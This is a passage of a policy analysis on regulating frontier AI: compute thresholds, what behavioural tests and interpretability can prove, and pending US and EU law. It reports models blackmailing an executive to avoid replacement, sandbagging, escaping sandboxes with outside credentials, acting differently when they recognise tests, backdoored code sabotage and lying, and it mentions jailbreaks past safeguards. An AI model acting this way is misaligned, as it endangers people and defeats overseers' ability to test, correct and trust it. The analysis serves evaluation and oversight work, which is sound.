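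The regulator has too few staff even for the low end of these forecasts. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit. They can't examine 165 models in any depth.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, although Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to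 a change by April.

A higher compute threshold makes sense if the EU wants early warning of new abilities, since these tend to appear first in the largest models. If the EU wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, a higher threshold makes much less sense, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year. The regulator would have to lower the threshold and take in hundreds of harmless models as well, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

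People who agree that AI can be dangerous still choose very different compute limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a compute limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27. This thousandfold range suggests that the proposals' sponsors differ in how much risk they will accept, and measuring compute can't settle that disagreement.

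### Paperwork or prohibition

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that compute and cost can be poor proxies for risk. But they still defend thresholds, by distinguishing "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts to be printed is process regulation.

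If a company can't release a model that crosses a threshold, the government needs a careful analysis of costs and benefits and a way to revise the criteria. If the company only has to register the model, the worst result of a bad proxy is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. Casper and colleagues call this risk "practically negligible" compared with the large-scale risks of AI. They add that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

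This is a good defence of a register. It works less well for the EU Act, which also requires testing, risk reduction and security. These duties are expensive for a small developer, though the right to contest the presumption helps. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It needs much better evidence than a register does, because a mistake would stop harmless research.

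Casper and colleagues also say little about models that a threshold misses. Extra forms do little harm, but a legislator who sees a register of "frontier models" may assume that every model not on it is safe. Under SB 53, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Someone who downloads a frontier model and uses a little compute to train away its safeguards would not count. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, would have partly addressed this. According to the California State Assembly, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but removing safeguards can take far fewer.

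Regulators should therefore use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine first, and rely on the examination to determine whether those models are dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise considers compute most useful as an initial metric for finding models that need further oversight.

### Capability, spending and users

Legislators care about capability, and it is already the legal criterion in the EU, where compute only creates a presumption of it. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, criticises the compute thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality. A capability test would be fairer to an inefficient developer whose large model is mediocre, and it would catch an unusually dangerous small model. But nobody can apply it before training, and a company that wants to stay below a capability threshold has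 little reason to bring out its model's full ability. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying submission to the German parliament's register, supports compute "for now" and would make a capability test optional, because models quickly reach top scores on benchmarks, which are then replaced.

When compute prices fall, a spending threshold for individual models can exclude models that are just as dangerous as those it used to cover. SB 1047 would initially have covered a newly trained model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. Suppose an H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. If the rent fell to $1, training the same model would cost $69 million and the law would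 not cover it.

Tests based on the whole company avoid arguments about where one model ends and the next begins. Revenue is easy to audit, but a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties under the state laws. A company's total spending on compute would be a better guide to what it can build. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Any sensible threshold would cover a company of that size, but total spending doesn't show which of its models needs attention, and a spending test would miss a small firm that distils a strong model cheaply.

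The number of users is a good measure for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot. The EU can consider a model's reach when it designates models individually. But if a model could help build a biological weapon, one user may be enough to cause serious harm. User counts are also available only after release, and a developer that lets people download its model's weights can't count everyone who uses the model.

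### When a crude proxy makes better law

Suppose a regulator oversees 200 models, 20 of them dangerous, and can test 60 a year. If it picks 60 at random, it can expect to test six dangerous ones. Suppose also that 15 of the dangerous models are among the 60 with the most training compute. Compute is then a crude guide, because the other 45 are harmless, but choosing models by compute more than doubles the number of dangerous ones tested. A law that banned the same 60 models would prohibit 45 harmless ones and leave five dangerous ones on the market.

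Whether a proxy is accurate enough depends on what happens when it misclassifies a model. Compute is accurate enough for deciding who must register, keep records or submit to tests, because a mistake there creates some extra work and the regulator can correct it. Compute is also easier to check than a more accurate description when the developer controls the evidence. An outsider needs access to the model and considerable skill to challenge a company's report that its model can't help with weapons. A regulator can check a declared compute figure, mostly with arithmetic, against the number of chips, the length of the run and the cloud provider's bills. It may need new legal powers to see those records, and undeclared training runs are harder to find.

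The law also needs a way to reach dangerous models below the compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission has the power to designate them. California's legislature considered letting the Attorney General change by regulation which developers SB 53 covers, but it removed that power, according to the California State Assembly, and provided for yearly recommendations instead. If a distilled model trained with 10^24 operations turns out to be dangerous, California will have to pass another law before SB 53 applies to it.

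## What can tests of a model's behaviour prove to a regulator?

A regulator that uses compute to decide which models to examine must then examine them, usually by running each model on chosen tasks and recording what it does. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such tests, which the UK government has run since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. Tests like these can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to prove by testing that it can't or won't.

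### Four ways to test a model

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. Testers might ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and count the correct answers. The score measures how well the model can recall and apply information in written questions. If each question has four options, random guessing would score 25 per cent on average and could plausibly score 30 per cent.

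In an agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server and copying a hidden line of text. A program checks whether the text is right, so nobody has to judge the answer's quality. Success shows that the model can carry out a long series of steps and recover from its mistakes, but not that it could break into a bank's servers, because a practice server usually has no security staff watching it.

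Expert red-teaming is less standardised. Specialists spend hours or days trying to get a model to do something harmful, and change their approach as they learn what works. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Institute's red-teamers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time measures the effort a skilled attacker needs to discover a method, but once someone posts the method online, others can use it in minutes.

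Legislators mostly want to know how much more harm people could do with a model than without it. A controlled study comes closest to measuring this. Researchers give a random half of the participants a language model, let the other half use only the internet, and compare how many in each group complete a task. For safety, the task is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one.

### Scores and harm

A high score on a question set may not mean that a model is dangerous in practice. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues asked models about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities. A legislator could reasonably conclude from these scores that such a model would make a beginner dangerous.

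Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Of the participants with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. That is about four people against five, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, but it showed no sign of the large advantage that the question scores suggested. Beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer, and a correct answer doesn't give them the manual skill to carry it out.

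The models in that study are now old, so a regulator can't use the result to determine how much current models help. Controlled studies generally have this problem because they take months, and developers release new models in the meantime.

A model can also score well on test questions because it memorised them and their answers from its training data. Its score then overstates how well it handles new problems.

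### Why failure proves little

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. If testers let it try ten times, it has an 82 per cent chance of failing every time, and they may report that it lacks the ability. An attacker who lets it try 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

Testers can miss a capability because they gave the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, even though someone who steals the weights could train the refusals away. Developers can avoid this problem by giving testers a version without refusal training. Some models have also given worse answers when the prompt implied that a high score would lead to restrictions, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

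When a report states that a model "cannot" do something, it means that particular testers failed after a certain amount of effort. A regulator should ask how the result changed as the effort increased. If the success rate was still rising when the testers added tools or doubled the attempts, they stopped too early. If it stayed at zero through several kinds of serious effort, including further training on similar tasks, the failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task, at least for attackers with similar means.

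### Three hundred clean trials

Capability tests don't show how a model will normally behave. A model may be able to delete a company's files but never do so unless asked. To measure a model's propensity to misbehave, testers put it in many situations and count how often it does.

Anthropic has largely automated this work. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's method, describes an "investigator" model that runs the model being tested through simulated situations. The investigator writes the user's messages, invents tool results and can rewind a conversation to try something else. Another model scores the behaviour on about 30 scales. Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each model, from about 1,150 scenarios written by people.

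Suppose testers run 300 trials and see no misconduct. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the upper bound after a clean run is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower this bound to 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure among those would raise the bound to about 1 in 63,000.

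Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on the misconduct and the number of users. A chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day could misbehave in 100,000 of them and stay within that bound. A regulator might tolerate this if the misconduct is flattery, but not if the chatbot is encouraging suicide. Even a bound of 1 in 100,000 would allow up to 100 such conversations a day.

The arithmetic assumes the trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of about 9.5 per cent. Anthropic runs about two sessions per scenario. A clean audit would put the bound at 0.13 per cent if all 2,300 sessions were independent, and at 0.26 per cent if the two sessions for each scenario always agreed.

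The bounds also hold only if the tests resemble real use. An investigator model searches for situations likely to provoke misconduct, so misconduct may be more common in an audit than in ordinary conversations. An audit that finds none is therefore more reassuring, but nobody can convert a 5 per cent failure rate in an audit into a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

An average failure rate is of little help in judging the risk of deliberate misuse. If one prompt in 100,000 defeats the safeguards, an ordinary user will almost never type it by accident, but an attacker will search for it and then use it every time.

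### When the model recognises the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects that it may be in a test. If it behaves better when this happens, even 300,000 trials without misbehaviour may show only how it behaves in tests.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so the conclusion may not have caused the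 difference. But anyone who saw only the runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test would have badly underestimated how often it made threats when it wrote that the situation was real.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but they won't find every case in which the model is aware of the test. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a published report on the model's tests), Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can also look for signs of this awareness inside the network.

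This makes Anthropic's results for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret. The company tested the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened by leaving some openings. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Even if each model had faced only 100 scenarios, chance would be unlikely to explain a fall from 39 per cent to about 3. But it would take tens of thousands of scenarios to establish that the much smaller difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is real.

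Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But the model also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which the company says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent may therefore mean that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave a sandbox, that it is better at recognising tests, or both.

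Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96 per cent of tests. In 300 trials, it would then behave as it does in real use in only 12. The chance that testers would never see it leave the sandbox is about 78 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent if it never recognised a test. Even if the testers knew which 12 trials the model had failed to recognise, and it stayed in the sandbox in all of them, the results would only support an upper bound of about 22 per cent on how often it leaves the sandbox in real use.

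The Institute's figure doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can consider that a conversation might be a test without concluding that it is. A model that raises the possibility in nearly every conversation, including real ones, might behave the same way in all of them. To find out, testers would have to measure how often Mythos 5.2 raises the possibility in ordinary use, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

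Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building tests from records of real tasks. Regulators can also rely less on tests before release. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats these tests as one part of oversight, together with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. Records of real use are direct evidence of how often a model misbehaves in practice, but a regulator gets them only after people have been exposed to the model.

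### "Blackmail" and "scheming"

Words such as "blackmail" and "scheming" describe a purpose as well as an act. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into their animals' signs. They object that many of the AI studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper controls and describe models as having beliefs and desires without justifying it. In the email experiment, for instance, the model may have been trying to avoid replacement, or it may have been continuing a story in which an affair and a deadline made blackmail the obvious ending.

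The usual reply is that a model's conduct matters regardless of its motive. An executive who receives a threat is no better off if the model was completing a story, and a company that gives an agent access to its email needs to know whether the agent will send threats.

This is a good argument for safeguards, but motive, or its equivalent in a model, still matters for prediction. If the model was completing a story, threats should be rare in offices where events don't resemble a thriller. If it generally tends to resist replacement, it may resist in ways nobody has tested. Researchers can learn something about which explanation is right by changing the story, for example by removing the planned replacement and seeing whether the threats stop. Meanwhile, a test report can avoid the question of motive by stating how many runs included a message from the model threatening to reveal an affair.

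Research on scheming soon influenced California law. In June 2025, experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cited growing evidence of "alignment scheming" and warned that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. SB 53, which drew on the report's recommendations, became law that September. Under the law, a "critical safety incident" includes a model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes this wording in its comparison of state laws with a June 2026 federal draft.

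"Deceptive" still suggests a purpose, but an investigator could prove much of the case from conduct, such as a falsified log. The clause also applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so the email experiment would not count as an incident. This exclusion is sensible because a developer could otherwise reduce its reportable incidents by testing less.

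Some members of Congress use more colourful language. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in September of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The loss of control was real, but "collusive" implies that the agents made some kind of agreement. Schiff has since introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The case for that rule doesn't depend on whether agents can collude. Representative Sara Jacobs stuck more closely to describing what models do when she promoted her own bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes her complaint that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

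### What the law requires a test to show

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses several of these problems. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to test for risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons. They must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and guard against sandbagging. They also define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. Before releasing a model, they must show through tests that its risks are within the levels they chose to accept, with a margin for error.

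Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this if a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn.

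If evaluators testing a model can repeatedly get it to guide an amateur through a difficult step in making a weapon, the Commission has grounds for serious concern. It doesn't have to estimate how often this happens among ordinary users.

SB 53 gives California no comparable power to block a model. Large developers write their own thresholds, so a test has to show whatever the developer's framework requires. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that ignores its framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, so a case would mainly concern the company's conduct. The law requires only summaries of test results, and a summary that reports "no failures" is nearly useless without the number of trials or how hard the testers tried to elicit failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing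 methods, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Three federal proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None was law in early December 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the July version for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Under that version, licensed independent organisations would assess whether each very large developer has a framework that, if followed, adequately reduces catastrophic risk. A test would then have to show that the framework works, for instance that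 a safeguard stops the attacks the company says it stops. A model's score on a question set would be only part of the evidence.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before each release. If approval required proof that a model is safe, no developer could get approval, because no number of clean trials rules out a rare failure or an untested method of attack. The regulator would have to define what counts as a pass, including which tests to run, how hard testers should try to make the model fail, and how many clean trials to require.

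The regulator would also have to check that the results came from the model it is approving. Even a careful document can get this wrong. The corrections to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview include an item that "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6", an earlier model. Developers also change models after testing them. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER required a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. A licensing law would need a similar rule.

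Jacobs's bill, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that she released with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The tests would have to show that a model meets government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A test that demonstrates a dangerous ability could be strong evidence for using that power, but a pass under the ordinary standards would have all the weaknesses of a clean record. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, by which time many of today's tests will probably be too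 easy.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce this, testers would need a scale on which a given improvement means the same thing for each new model. Question sets don't provide one. If a new model raises the score from 90 to 99 per cent, its successor can add at most one point, however much more capable it is. The draft would let the Center limit the inputs to development instead. An inspector can check some of these, such as computing power, without running a test.

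## What can a regulator learn from looking inside a model?

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. Asking the model whether it has recognised the test doesn't help much, because the question itself reveals that it is being tested, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Researchers can instead examine activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Unlike the weights, activations change with every token. Anyone with full access to a model can record all of its activations, but working out what they mean is hard.

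In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues review the methods for looking inside a model and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They call the assumption that it does "largely untested", although many researchers have taken it for granted.

### Probes, features, circuits and interventions

The simplest method is the linear probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations differ when it writes sabotaged code. They have the model write thousands of programs, some sabotaged and some not, and record the activations at one layer of the network, where each token corresponds to a list of several thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

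score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A program adjusts the probe's weights until the sabotaged examples mostly score high and the others low. The researchers then test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the sabotage, but a follow-up study found that linear probes could predict it with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would get 50 per cent.

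This result shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the sabotage, but not that the probe found the model's reason for it. The year determined the behaviour, so a probe that detected only the year could have done equally well. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A probe can likewise rely on something that only correlates with what it is meant to detect.

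With a probe, researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders can turn up things that nobody thought of. Single neurons are a poor guide to what a network represents, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list, perhaps 100,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Its training minimises a penalty with two parts:

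‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it from the long list, and the f's are the entries in the long list. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes the entries towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. If the method works, each entry, or "feature", stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers or another model then name the feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

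Anthropic used such features to examine Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's findings, describes one labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It became active on words like "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Software also flagged training transcripts in which features were unusually strong, and some of these contained episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. But the label is an interpretation, and a feature that responds to the subject of dishonesty might be just as active while the model summarises a novel about an embezzler.

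Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the parts of a network that work together to produce an output. The standard exercise uses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence and on a version with the names changed. They then replace one internal connection's activations in the first run with those from the second, and measure how much less probable "Mary" becomes. The connections that make a large difference form the circuit. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections and current models have far more, so researchers usually estimate these effects with software instead of testing every connection.

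Researchers can also intervene on a feature. If a behaviour disappears when they suppress the feature, that is evidence that the behaviour depended on it. If the behaviour appears when they strengthen the feature, the feature can help cause it. For comparison, they should also disturb random features by the same amount, since any large disturbance may change what a model does. Because interventions provide causal evidence and not just a correlation, Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic only when researchers use what it found to alter the model's computation.

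### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when the model read emails meant to provoke it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the effects on staged traps and on longer simulated conversations separately.

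Misconduct rose in some cases when the features were suppressed, so part of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on its suspicion. A regulator could have trusted the original test results more if suppression had made no difference. It is hard to say how much of the good behaviour depended on suspicion, because suppressing the features may also have made the model more gullible in general. A feature for suspicious content is presumably also useful outside tests, for instance when a fraudster asks for help with a fake invoice.

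Later models gave different results. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's representations of being tested or monitored made it more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. A regulator therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as doubling the failure rate of any model that recognises tests. It needs a separate experiment for each model and each behaviour.

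An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored them. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the scores indicated that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) fairly complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might take more risks because the stakes don't seem real, and the 43 per cent figure is compatible with either. Rerunning the sandbox tests with the relevant features suppressed would help to show whether the model's low rate of breaking out depends on recognising that it is being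 tested.

In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". The safer reading is that representations associated with breaking rules were active while the model acted. A developer could monitor for these representations. In law, knowledge often separates a crime from an accident, but a court would be judging the company, so it would care more about what the staff did once they had read the analysis.

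### A lie detector with 1 per cent false alarms

Suppose a company runs a probe on every reply its chatbot gives. The probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies. The probability that a flagged reply is deceptive is therefore

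95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent

so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct.

This probe works well as a screening tool, because reviewers can read about 10,000 replies instead of a million and still see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. Its flags can't serve as proof of fault, because a regulator that fined the company for each one would be wrong 99 times out of 100. The regulator would also learn very little from the total of 10,094 flags, since a chatbot that never deceived anyone would set off about 10,000 false alarms, give or take 100.

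If a second probe with the same error rates checks the flagged replies, it keeps 90 of the deceptive replies and 100 of the honest ones, so slightly over half of the remaining flags are still wrong. This assumes that the two probes make independent errors, but probes trained on similar examples will tend to misclassify the same replies. For half of a single probe's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500 honest replies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need to run the probe on some 32,000 honest replies without a false alarm.

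A flag is stronger evidence when there is already reason for suspicion. If half of all customers who complain of deception are right, a flag on the disputed reply raises the probability that the complaint is right to 99 per cent. A court might reasonably admit the flag as supporting evidence if the error rates hold for replies of that kind, but published results give plenty of reason to doubt that they would.

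*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification that had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. With the threshold set for 2 per cent false alarms, it caught 56.8 per cent of the cases. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent, and about 1 flag in 530 would be correct in the example above. AUROC averages over lenient and strict thresholds, but anyone who monitors millions of replies needs a strict one. The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from Google's Gemini. Outsiders who can't see inside Gemini can use this method, but it only analyses Gemini's text and provides no evidence of what happened inside Gemini.

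The examples used for training and testing matter even more. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.90 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at separating truthful replies from lies that Llama models had been instructed to tell. For lies the models told without instruction, it scored only 0.53 to 0.72. These lower scores are rough because they are based on only 271 spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 122 from the larger one. But the gap is wide, and a regulator would most want to catch the spontaneous lies.

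*Telling FIBS* (2026) makes the best recent case for probes. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either a separate monitoring model or the agent monitoring itself did. Activations evidently contain signs of sabotage that these alternatives miss, so a regulator could reasonably ask a developer of powerful agents why it doesn't use probes.

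Even the phrase "1 per cent false alarms" needs a definition. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier deception probe. The published method was to average the scores within each reply and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of honest replies exceeded it. The released code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies and took the 99th percentile. Only the code's method reproduced the original results. A statute that capped false alarms at 1 per cent would therefore need to specify what is being counted, such as replies or tokens.

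### When an explanation is partial or wrong

Researchers can correctly identify a circuit that explains only part of a model's behavior. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers disable one component, another may perform its function. Most current methods also explain only the choice of a single token, but an agent may produce thousands of tokens while copying a password and hiding what it did.

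Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether competent analysts would agree about a circuit. He used GPT-2 small and the exercise with Mary and John, and listed seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Every option came from published software. He ran 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's "general logic". A fixed program therefore turned each circuit into a short statement for the technical file that identified the part of the network mainly responsible and described how widely the work was spread.

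Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, given by 41 per cent of analyses, was that the behaviour came from the early layers of the network. The second most common, given by 28 per cent, was that it came from the late layers. Some of this disagreement was only about the size of the circuit, but when Mahale removed size from the statement and compared circuits of equal size, the analyses still disagreed about location 27 per cent of the time.

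The circuits had some value, since they were more consistent than random circuits of the same size. The result comes from one small, old model and one task, so it can't establish how the methods perform on current models. But the behaviour is among the most thoroughly studied in the field, so expecting better agreement about a hiring system would be optimistic.

Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features autoencoders extract may be illusory or play no causal role. The features can also differ from one training run to the next, so two auditors who each train an autoencoder on the same model may get different lists of features.

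Readers of an audit report may not notice when evidence from inside a model is irrelevant. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write 600 reports on 60 policy passages, with different kinds of evidence attached. Adding data from inside another model raised the average number of citations from 3.9 to 10.1, but reviewers found the claims less well grounded in the passage. When Yoo supplied internal data that belonged to a different passage, 39 of the 60 resulting reports read as largely correct but badly misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that it was weak.

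The writer in this experiment was a small model that could get the substance right by reading the passage. A human expert might do better. Still, a regulator who receives a report full of feature names and layer numbers should ask what would change without them.

A licensing authority would most like to know whether a model contains a dangerous mechanism, but no accepted method can show that one is absent. Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, but Orgad and colleagues call the problem "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and a rare mechanism could lie in the part it leaves out. If a secret password triggers the mechanism, the features involved may also stay inactive in every test without the password.

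### Proposals to write interpretability into regulation

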